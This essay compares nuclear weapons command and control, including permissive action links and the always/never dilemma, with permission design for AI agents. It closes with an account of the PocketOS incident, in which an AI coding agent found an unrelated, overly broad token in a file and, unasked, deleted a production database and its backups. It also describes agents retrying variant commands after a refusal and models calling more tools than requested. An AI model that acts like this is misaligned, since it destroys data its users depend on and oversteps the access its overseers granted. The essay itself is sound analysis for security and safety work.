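# Delegating authority to AI agents: the always/never problem from nuclear command to software permissions

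## The always/never problem and what it means for an AI agent's permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases. Suppose a company tells one to clean up its servers overnight by deleting old logs, shutting down test machines that nobody uses and clearing out stale backups. If the agent asks permission before every deletion, it will sit idle until the staff come in at nine, and the disks will still be full. But if it goes ahead once when it should have stopped, for example by shutting down an "unused" machine that holds the customer database, the mistake can cost the company more than a year of tidy servers saves. The company wants the agent always to take the actions it asked for and never to take any others.

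Since early in the nuclear age, governments with nuclear weapons have wanted them always to fire when leaders properly order it, even just after a surprise attack has wrecked half the chain of command, and never to fire for any other reason. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. The two demands are hard to meet together because measures that serve one tend to weaken the other. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) gives two examples. If leaders let lower-level commanders use the weapons on their own, they save time when an attack comes but remove layers of authorisation that would have stopped an unwanted launch. If they supervise every step closely, they guard against an unwanted launch but slow the response and tempt an enemy to strike first.

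"Never" covers two requirements, which *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) distinguishes as safety (the weapon does not go off by accident) and security (nobody fires it without authority). In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52, flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unprotected on a runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed. That was a safety lapse, involving no ill will. An AI agent that misreads a label and deletes the wrong database commits the same kind of lapse.

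The US government has set numerical standards for parts of both demands, and the "never" standards are far stricter. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per accident. Those limits apply before the weapon receives its enabling signals, so they cover hazards such as lightning and plane crashes and have little to do with a rogue officer. On the "always" side, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) reports that US Strategic Command rates the radio link between its airborne command posts and the missile silos as fully satisfactory at 99% connectivity and unacceptable below 96%. The command also has the services estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry out every step in time. It leaves that estimate out of its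 figure for weapon reliability, so Hayes concludes that the overall chance of meeting the "always" demand is unknown.

The "always" and "never" demands do not conflict everywhere. US warheads contain a weaklink, a part that must be intact for the weapon to work and that fails early in a fire or crash, before the electrical lock on the firing circuit can fail. This makes the weapon safer and barely reduces its reliability, since nobody expects a warhead to work after it has sat in a burning bomber. Similarly, an agent that only tidies logs can do its job without access to payroll. It makes sense to adopt restrictions like this before debating ones that would make an agent safer but less useful.

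### The third demand

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add civilian control to "always" and "never" and call the result a trilemma. Political leaders wanted much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones, and this demand is distinct from "never". Predelegation is authority granted in advance to act under stated conditions without a further order. A general who fires under those conditions has broken no rule, but no civilian made the decision to fire at that moment. Feaver and Geers judge that predelegation strengthens "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control, because a commander who holds everything needed to give a legitimate order can also make an illegitimate one look legitimate to everyone further down the chain of command. Civilian control can also weaken "always", because if only the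 president can give the order, an enemy could prevent the weapons from being used by killing the president.

For an AI agent, the counterpart of civilian control is continuing control by the principal, the person or body whose authority the agent uses (here, the company). *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a legal right to send a machine to act on one's account, and includes this control in the definition. The right is revocable, it leaves the account holder as the contracting party, and it covers only what the account holder could already do. On this view, delegation without revocation starts to look like giving the account away. An agent could delete only the right files all year and still fail this requirement if nobody at the company knew how to cut off its access.

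### Who holds the ability to act, and from when

Specialists divide the measures into positive and negative control. Positive control, such as spare radio links, ensures that a proper order gets through and takes effect. Negative control blocks everything else. Examples of negative control are the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code, and the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in any critical action. Arceneaux found that writers use the terms positive and negative control inconsistently.

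A state that leans towards negative control has an assertive system, in which the leadership keeps the ability to act to itself. A state that leans towards positive control has a delegative system, which gives subordinates that ability in advance. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, ties the difference to what happens when no message comes from the centre. An assertive system fails safe, because nobody can launch without a message, while a delegative system fails deadly, because the people holding the weapons can still use them. The overnight agent needs a similar default for when it sends a question at three in the morning and nobody replies: either it leaves the machine alone or it carries on.

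Narang and Arceneaux both classify states by the ability to launch, which is different from the authority to launch. A submarine crew, for example, may have the ability without the authority. Both also point out that every state eventually hands the ability down, because somebody at the bottom of the chain of command has to fire the missile. Arceneaux therefore sorts states into three types by when in a crisis this happens.

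| Type | When subordinates get the ability to fire | State of the weapons in peacetime | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Fully assembled, few or no technical locks | Accidental or unauthorised use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Components close together, locks (if any) easy to bypass | Unintended escalation |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Components far apart, extensive locks | An enemy destroys the leadership before it can order a reply |

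Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one. Narang counts the Cold War United States among the few states that delegated authority in peacetime, partly because its missile submarines could fire after losing contact with Washington. He suspects that most regional nuclear powers fit the conditional pattern, and warns that they may become "dangerously delegative" early in a conflict. He infers from open sources that Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime and would loosen that control sharply once the Indian army mobilised. People with little practice at handling live weapons would then be responsible for them under extreme stress.

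Companies also choose when to hand over authority. Giving an agent permanent administrator access is at the delegative end of the range, while requiring approval for each deletion just before it happens is at the assertive end. Delegation is conditional when a company restricts its agent's access until the website goes down, then gives it access to everything so that it can fix the fault.

### What an agent's permissions consist of

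The model inside an agent acts only by producing tool calls, each a request for the surrounding software to carry out one action. *AgentTrust* (2026) lists actions such as shell commands, web requests, database queries, operations on cloud accounts and software installs, and notes that a single call can wipe a filesystem or send a company's secrets to an attacker. Because the call exists as text before the software carries it out, a guard program can intercept it and allow it, warn about it, block it or pass it to a human.

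If the call goes to another system, that system usually requires a credential, a secret such as an API token or a password that makes it accept the command. Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers. A cloud provider that receives a valid token with a wide enough scope will delete the machine, even if the agent was told to delete only unused ones, because the provider never receives that instruction. A credential's scope can therefore let an agent do things its instructions don't authorize. Nuclear planners worry about the same gap between ability and authority with their submarine crews.

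There are ways to narrow the problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys credentials that carry explicit limits, including tokens that an agent can weaken but never strengthen before passing them to another agent. The cryptography keeps the scope from growing, but it doesn't guarantee that the initial scope was right, and in some of these designs an AI model picks that scope. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes setting permissions according to the stakes, with standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, tighter ones for areas such as healthcare, and automatic revocation for both.

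### When to let an action run

Somebody, or some program, still has to decide about each call. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrongful, C_w the cost of a wrongful action and C_b the cost of blocking a proper one. Letting the action run costs p × C_w on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_b. Letting it run is cheaper when

p × C_w < (1 − p) × C_b

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: allow the action only when

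p < C_b / (C_b + C_w).

Suppose a wrongful deletion costs the company $20,000 in recovery work and lost business, and blocking a proper one wastes $20 of somebody's time. A deletion is then worth running only if the chance that it is wrongful is below 20/20,020, or about 0.1%. Even a 1% chance is about ten times too high.

The idea is an old one in statistics. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) adapts it from Chow's reject rule, under which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence falls below a level determined by the costs, and applies it to voice agents that can ask a question before they act. If a question costs $5 and always brings the right answer, then with the costs above, asking is better than both other choices for every p between 0.025% and 75%. That range covers nearly everything an agent might be unsure about, so the agent would ask a great many questions.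 It is also a strong assumption that the answers are always right. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) warns that a human in the loop who lacks the time or the understanding to judge is only a formality. And when nobody is available to answer, a question costs roughly as much as a block, because the work stops either way.

The harm a mistaken call can do varies widely. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a read-only search and an irreversible money transfer that each have a 20% chance of being mistaken. A guard based only on the chance of error treats them alike. In the paper's simulation of 20-step tasks, that kind of guard left 14.75% of tasks with a harmful side effect. A guard that also took account of consequences and reversibility cut this to 7.02% with the same amount of computation. Simply multiplying probability by consequence lowered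 it further, to 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to a human for approval. All of these figures rest on assumed success rates for each kind of intervention, so they are useful for comparing the rules but little help in estimating how often a real agent would do harm.

Real models seem to apply the wrong threshold. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests like "check my balance" and counted the tools each model called beyond the smallest set the literal request required. All seven overreached, by factors from 1.18 to 2.39. DeepSeek-v3 overreached least but missed the most necessary calls, while GLM-5.2 missed the fewest and was among the worst for overreach. This is direct evidence of the always/never trade-off in agents. The researchers derive the same cost ratio as above and suggest, without claiming to have found the mechanism, that the models behave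 as if leaving out a needed call were much worse than making an unneeded one. Their measure is strict, since some users would welcome the extra information, and the excess calls exposed private data but destroyed nothing. Wording mattered more than anything else they varied. Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague ones, such as "clean up the servers", produced 2.7 times the necessary calls. Giving the models an exact list of permitted tools cut the overreach substantially without lowering task completion, but this requires someone to know the list in advance.

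The weak point in the formula is p, which the company has to estimate for an agent whose aims it cannot inspect. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who hands a risky decision to an AI that may be working for or against the designer. They prove that if there are no limits on how likely the recommended treatment is to succeed, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

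### Requiring both checks, or either

Whether adding a second check helps depends on how the company combines the two. Suppose each check passes a proper order 99% of the time and a wrongful order 1% of the time, and that the two err independently.

| Arrangement | Proper orders that pass | Wrongful orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 99% | 1% |
| Both checks must pass the order | 98.01% | 0.01% |
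| Either check is enough | 99.99% | 1.99% |

Requiring approval from both checks makes missed dangers (wrongful actions that a safeguard lets through) a hundred times rarer but roughly doubles false blocks (proper actions that a safeguard stops). Accepting approval from either check makes false blocks a hundred times rarer but roughly doubles missed dangers. The two-person rule requires both approvals, while a second, independent route for sending launch orders allows either route to suffice. No way of combining these two checks reduces both kinds of error at once.

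Requiring both checks to approve an action is better when more than 0.1% of the delegate's proposals are wrongful, and accepting approval from either is better below that rate, which is the same break-even point as before. If one in a hundred proposals is wrongful, requiring both checks costs the company about $41,000 in errors over 100,000 proposed actions at the costs above, and accepting either costs about $398,000. If only one in 100,000 is wrongful, requiring both still costs about $40,000, nearly all of it from false blocks, and accepting either costs about $600. Companies with the same two checks should therefore combine them differently depending on whether they trust their agents.

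The benefit of a second check depends heavily on how independent it is of the first. Two officers who read the same false warning will tend to make the same mistake, and so will two copies of one AI model reviewing the same command. In the extreme case, where the second check always agrees with the first, requiring both gives the same 99% and 1% as one check alone.

The table describes one order, judged once, but an agent that looks for ways to finish its task may respond to a refusal by trying another command with the same effect. If it tries a hundred variants, and a single check judges each one independently with a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. If each variant must pass both checks, the chance is about 1%. These chances would be lower if the checks recognised the purpose behind the commands, and higher if the agent learned from each refusal.

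### Who has carried the comparison to AI

Earlier work has also compared AI with nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable where specialists in both fields discussed what the nuclear age can teach about AI. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) draws on a false alarm of 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and it took people comparing different warning systems to establish that there were none. That is a good argument for keeping humans involved, but false alarms illustrate only the "never" half of the problem. They don't show how much human involvement hinders carrying out a genuine order when time is short.

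Feaver and Geers applied the idea of predelegation to cyber conflict. They expected the always/never dilemma to be less strict there than with nuclear weapons, because networks are attacked almost constantly and the United States plainly tolerates a good deal of low-level damage. Much the same is true of AI agents. A company can watch thousands of deletions, count the mistakes and adjust its threshold, which nobody can do with nuclear launches.

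Ozzie Gooen's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, a case study in his online Delegation Risk Framework, is the most explicit attempt to put both failures on one scale. For the United States, he multiplies five probabilities, from a false alarm being believed to a launch crew going along with it, and gets about two unauthorised launches per million years. At $50 trillion of damage each, the expected damage is $105 million a year. The figure for failing to retaliate after a real attack is $495 million a year. The Soviet arrangement, which includes a semi-automatic system for striking back after the leadership is dead, has a total expected damage of $275 million a year, compared with $600 million for the American one.

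The probabilities are guesses. Gooen, who wrote the framework in a few days with much help from the AI model Claude, calls its numbers "illustrative, not validated" in *About This Site*. The ranking is also sensitive to them. He puts the yearly chance of a nuclear attack at one in 10,000, but if it were one in 100,000, the American system would come out ahead, at about $155 million against $230 million. The British figures also contain an error. His inputs give $2.1 billion a year for a mistaken launch, but his table lists $210 million. Correcting this moves Britain from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

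## Permissive action links: separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it

Before coded locks, American presidents controlled nuclear weapons by keeping them away from the armed forces. Wellerstein (2019) points out in *NC3 Decision Making* that Harry Truman did not give the bombs to the military. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held them. Early designs made this easy because the fissile core was a separate capsule that the crew inserted shortly before use, and the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it.

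That changed in the late 1950s. The military wanted weapons ready at short notice, and from 1957 new weapons arrived with the core already sealed inside. Stevens (2001) describes the consequences in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, drawing on three decades as an engineer at Sandia, which designs the electrical and safety systems of US warheads. When civilians held the capsule, a soldier who wanted to misuse a bomb first had to get the core from someone else, but a sealed weapon already contained everything it needed to explode. The permissive action link (PAL) was an attempt to restore the old separation through engineering.

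### Weapons on allied runways

The problem was worst in Europe, where the United States assigned some of its weapons to allied aircraft and missile units while keeping formal custody. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases in December 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as their adviser. They found an aircraft on alert on a German runway, with working nuclear weapons aboard and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

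Agnew had already seen a better answer. Many warheads carried sensors that kept them from arming until they detected a condition such as the acceleration of a launch. A demolition charge isn't launched, so a Sandia engineer, Don Wilkes, had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. The switch was meant to prevent accidents, but Agnew realised that if someone else kept the pulse pattern, it would also stop the people holding the weapon from using it.

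The military services resisted from the start. They insisted on changing the name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link", and some official studies in 1961 concluded that guards were enough. According to the National Security Archive, however, President Kennedy wondered whether control of weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", and he halted further deployments until there were plans to lock the weapons.

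On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 160. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American units. An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, sets out four things that a lock might be for, in order of difficulty:

- stopping a lone psychotic individual
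- meeting the legal and political requirement of US control
- stopping American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat
- making the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that had seized them

Wiesner thought the available hardware would give "probably decisive" protection against the individual and would deter the troops. Protecting a weapon after a seizure would need more development, so that it would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. He priced five programmes, from $2.9 million for the most exposed missiles and aircraft to $23.4 million for everything, with completion in August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest. The work took much longer than planned. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. Popular retellings such as Commonplace Facts (2020)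 wrongly say the work was finished by September 1962, almost two years ahead of Wiesner's schedule.

Wiesner also saw that the lock left open the hardest question, which was who should hold the code. Any level of command could hold it. The weapon would be as ready as before if the American officer guarding it had the code, but unusable until a message arrived if a distant headquarters had it. In an emergency, headquarters could return to the old arrangement by releasing the code to the field. The same lock can therefore serve an assertive system or a delegative one, depending on who has the code and when.

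### How the lock works

The US government keeps the details secret, but published accounts agree on the outline. A 1961 memo from Los Alamos and Sandia describes a small decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector on the outside. The decoder's switch interrupts the arming circuits. When the right code arrives through the cable, the switch closes and the weapon can arm.

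Someone who has the weapon but not the code can try to guess it. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and at ten seconds a try a thief could test them all in about 28 hours. Later PALs therefore allow only a limited number of wrong tries. If a six-digit lock allowed ten, for example, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 100,000. The limit counters persistence, which defeats a check that judges each attempt on its own. It also weakens the "always" side, because a frightened crew that mistypes the code too often is locked out too. According to some accounts, the newest PALs then disable the weapon, which has to go back to the factory.

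The other way to defeat the lock is to wire around it. This was fairly easy with the first PALs, which engineers had simply attached to the weapon's circuitry. They later buried the lock inside the weapon and enclosed it, or in some designs the whole weapon, in a protective skin. Breaking the skin causes damage that makes a nuclear detonation impossible. Writers in the 1980s reported a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory would fail without the code, though outsiders cannot check this.

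The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference on weapon design, lists the following types.

| Category | Lock | Wrong codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mechanical combination lock | No limit listed |
| A | Four-digit electromechanical switch | No limit listed |
| B | Four-digit switch, also operable from the aircraft | Later versions lock until reset |
| C | Six-digit switch with one code | Lockout after a limited number of tries |
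| D | Six-digit switch with several codes | Lockout after a limited number of tries |
| F | Twelve-digit switch with several codes | Lockout after a limited number of tries |

The multiple codes in categories D and F matter more than the extra digits because they let headquarters unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked. Some codes only produce a convincing response for training, and others disable the weapon. Each code has a scope, as a software permission does. As late as 1981, about half of the US weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

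### Strong links, weak links and a number for "never"

A PAL is meant to stop unauthorized people from using a weapon. Fire, lightning and crashes need a different defence. In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, held. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that this was little comfort because many such switches ran on a small motor that needed 28 volts from the aircraft, which a loose wire could supply in a crash just as a crew member could.

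An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and concluded that a yearly chance of one in 125 was acceptable for an accidental atomic bomb explosion. Later estimates were hard to compare because they varied in whether they covered one weapon or the whole stockpile, and a year or a lifetime, and only some factored in the low odds of an accident happening at all. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the military committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits in a letter that *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces. The Pentagon still uses those limits, which restrict the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT to one in a billion per weapon lifetime and one in a million per accident.

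The "per accident" limit is strict because designers can't count the rarity of accidents toward meeting it. The limits are also per weapon, so if 10,000 weapons each just meet the lifetime limit, the chance that any of them goes off in normal conditions is about one in 100,000.

It is one thing to set such a limit and another to show that a weapon meets it. There had been far too few accidents to estimate anything from, so Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components to see what they did. Circuit boards melted and shorted, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and switches closed on impact. The design they developed in response, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, assumes that nobody can foresee every accident. It works in stages:

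1. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the weapon, creating an exclusion region that stray electricity cannot enter.
2. The arming signal has to get through somehow, so the opening has a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that closes only for one specific pattern. If it receives a wrong pattern, it locks in the safe position.
3. A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so the weak link sits inside the region and fails before the barrier does.

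One version of the pattern has 24 events, each of one of two kinds, so a random sequence would match it about once in 17 million tries. A PAL code has to be secret because a thief could otherwise look it up, but this pattern guards against accidents such as fires, so it is usually not classified.

The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the failure rates of two safety subsystems. If each fails in one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail in one in a million. Testing the combined figure directly would take about three million trials without a failure to give 95% confidence, while testing one subsystem to one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Wolfgang notes that direct testing would use up far more parts than the weapons ever need. But the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If one accident in 100,000 defeats both subsystems together,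 the combined chance of failure rises to about eleven in a million, eleven times the limit, and improving each subsystem separately cannot bring it within the limit.

Nobody set a comparable number for deliberate misuse. Stevens writes that the risk depends on the threat and can't be meaningfully expressed as a probability. That seems right. Lightning is equally likely to strike whether or not the engineers have left a gap, but a thief looks for the gap, as does an AI agent that tries other routes after a refusal.

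Sandia also kept the safety devices and the PAL physically apart, and had different groups design them. Both are open switches in the arming circuit. The safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, while the PAL should close soon after a proper order so that the weapon is ready.

The two kinds of protection came into conflict when the Air Force put the B61-5 bomb on alert under old F-4 aircraft, which could not send the strong link's pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the pattern on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead used a switch on the bomb's casing to bypass the strong link at loading. The aircraft then stood on peacetime alert without one of the bomb's two main protections against accidental detonation.

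### Why the services resisted

Every additional switch is another part that can fail and turn the weapon into a dud. The Army raised this objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to add acceleration sensors to missile warheads. In his memo, Wiesner dismissed the same worry about PALs, arguing that the device was simple. As far as the published record shows, he was right about the lock itself, but the batteries that powered the PAL equipment in Europe, and their chargers, soon developed reliability problems. Stevens recalls that the Sandia engineers who went out to help met extreme resentment among the troops.

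Some of the resistance had little to do with engineering. *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post on a cryptography mailing list, attributes much of it to senior generals who distrusted Kennedy and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. *Re: "The secret code is 00000000"* (Bellovin, 2004) argues that the Pentagon came to like PALs because they let it station weapons close to the West German border. A Soviet advance might have overrun those weapons within hours, so it would have been too dangerous to put them there without locks. PALs were meant to serve the "never" requirement, but by allowing these deployments they also helped somewhat with "always".

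The Navy did not want that trade-off. A missile submarine carries no foreign crew, an enemy is unlikely to capture it, and messages reach it slowly and unreliably when it is submerged. For more than three decades after NSAM 160, missile submarines therefore relied on procedures that involved much of the crew and required no code from outside. The Navy added a coded control only in the late 1990s. The exemption follows from comparing the harm any safeguard prevents with the harm it can cause. A lock would have stopped few wrongful launches from a submarine, but could have blocked every proper launch if a single message failed to arrive.

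### The eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns the Minuteman, the long-range missile that the United States keeps in silos on its own territory. NSAM 160 did not cover it. More than a year later, in August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) still deferred a decision until a feasibility report came in. But Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, remembered personally making sure that the missiles got locks.

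Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, described his reply to McNamara in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). He replied that the locks had been installed, but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set them all to zeros. Crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had dialled in anything else. By his account, the command worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

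Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether this was true. The Air Force answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Its document also showed Congress a launch panel from the period when crews had to receive a code from outside before launching.

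In a rebuttal, Blair (2015) objected that this panel dated from after a change in 1977 that the Air Force had failed to mention. He cited three documents:

- The 1973 technical manual shows a panel with eight code dials and gives their normal setting as 00000000. To enable the missiles, a crew member turns one switch. The checklist has no step for entering a code.
- The 1978 manual has a new step, in which the crew enters an unlock code before turning the switch.
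- Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 describes a plan to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. To make that safe, the command had to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from it. From then on the code would arrive with the launch order.

The third document is the strongest evidence because the command wrote it and had no reason to invent a weakness of its own. It settles the point that matters for control, because it shows that before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles without a code from higher authority.

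It is less certain that the code was literally eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, with the working code stored somewhere in the equipment. If so, the Air Force's sentence would be accurate but still mislead Congress. Blair's account of the command's motive rests on his own word. The reason for the eventual change is also less flattering to him than his first article suggested. In that article, he mentioned the change straight after his campaign about terrorists seizing a launch centre, and Bellovin credits the campaign, but the explanation in the command's history concerns sleep.

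Bellovin also points out that the Minuteman lock was not strictly a PAL, because it controlled the launching equipment and was not inside the warhead. A thief who unbolted the warhead would have left the lock behind.

Today, crews cannot enable a missile without codes from the National Security Agency and Strategic Command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

### What the locks depended on

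A PAL needs a channel that can still deliver the unlock code during a nuclear war. Wiesner argued that any force able to receive an order to fire could also receive a number, and the post-1977 Minuteman procedure applies this idea by putting the code in the launch message. If the order and the code travelled separately, each with a 99% chance of arriving, both would get through about 98% of the time. In one message they arrive or fail together, so the lock adds almost no further risk of failure. Combining them doesn't help if the message never arrives, and Hayes found that the United States does not know, among other things, how likely that is in a real war. Governments that most fear this failure are tempted by predelegation, and a commander who is to act without further orders must already have the code.

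The system also benefits from how rarely anyone needs to unlock the weapons. The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so its highest authorities can release each code. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the system concentrates on preventing use before the president has authorised any, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. An AI agent is always in that later phase, with some use already authorised. If a person spent one minute releasing a code for each of 1,000 tool calls, it would take almost 17 hours. A company will eventually issue a standing code instead, which leaves the agent's tools unlocked.

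Finally, a warhead does nothing to unlock itself. The designers had to guard against thieves, allied pilots and desperate lieutenants, who all had to work on the weapon from outside, usually in a hurry and with few tries. Because the weapon could not look for its own code, a slip of paper in a safe could, for a long time, be good enough. A software agent can read the files around it, which often contain credentials that unlock other systems.

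## The PocketOS deletion: an agent that found a key with too much power

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent found such a credential at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder published his account the next day on X. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

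1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the service where mistakes should not reach customers. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway.
3. It needed a Railway token to do that, so it went looking and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
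4. It sent a single "volumeDelete" request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.

The volume held the production database, which customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

When Crane asked the agent why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a model asked to explain itself composes a plausible account after the fact. The agent also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover a web request to a hosting company. Crane concludes more broadly that such instructions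 are "advisory, not enforcing".

### Date, outage and recovery

News reports disagree on the basic facts, partly because some repeated Crane's post after it was out of date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. But Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", which was Friday 24 April. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing gives the same date.

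The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report a 30-hour outage, but Crane's figure of 30 hours was the time between the deletion and his post. His customers were working again by then from a three-month-old backup, so the complete outage was shorter. He doesn't say how long it lasted.

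The OECD entry also mentions "significant data loss", which was accurate on the Saturday. Three months of reservations and new accounts were missing, rental firms could not look up customers standing at the counter, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane announced this on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message dated Monday, though time zones could explain the difference. Crane credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring everything within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. But PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days in total, and no one has reported that any of it was permanently lost.

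### Crane's account and Railway's

Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not work, but blames Railway more. Railway's API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, its tokens had "blanket" permissions, and the company stored backups in the same volume as the data.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, an engineer on its developer relations team, concedes the central point. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but they could not undo one made through the API. Railway had documented the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread, a customer asked Railway to restore a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee answered that API deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS fared better because Railway also keeps off-site copies in case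 of disasters such as a data centre failure. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Given the answer on the forum, no customer should count on being able to recover a volume from those copies.

Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively an administrator's. Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed and that PocketOS had created the broadest kind, though he admits that Railway's setup page did little to steer users away from it. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment within a project. Each type limits where a token works, but only the permissions that users approve for third-party apps limit what it can do there. If PocketOS needed its token for the live service's domains, even the narrowest type could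 apparently still have deleted the live database.

That gap remained months later, in August 2026, when a customer, dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to give to an agent and learned that Railway had none. The accepted answer suggested written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but such instructions had already failed at PocketOS.

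Within days, Railway did change how it handles deletions. Volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, and Railway also delays deleting backups. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that a script or an "overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data with a single request. Abdelwahab also directs customers to an interface for AI tools that offers a fixed set of actions, issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and leaves no token on disk. He writes that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" there. That claim is too strong, because the fixed set limits an agent only while the agent uses that interface, and the PocketOS agent went looking for a token elsewhere. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

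### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Tokens like this one violate the principle of least privilege, a security engineering rule that each program should get only the access its job requires. A token for managing domains should be able to manage domains and nothing else.

Companies constantly break the rule, often because providers don't offer narrow permissions. Qovery (2026), which sells a competing platform, explains that providers bundle permissions into roles, so a token that can modify an environment can often delete it too. In August, Qovery introduced tokens that customers can limit to specific actions. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote the same month that the technology for tightly scoped tokens already exists, but that broad access often remains after a move to modern systems.

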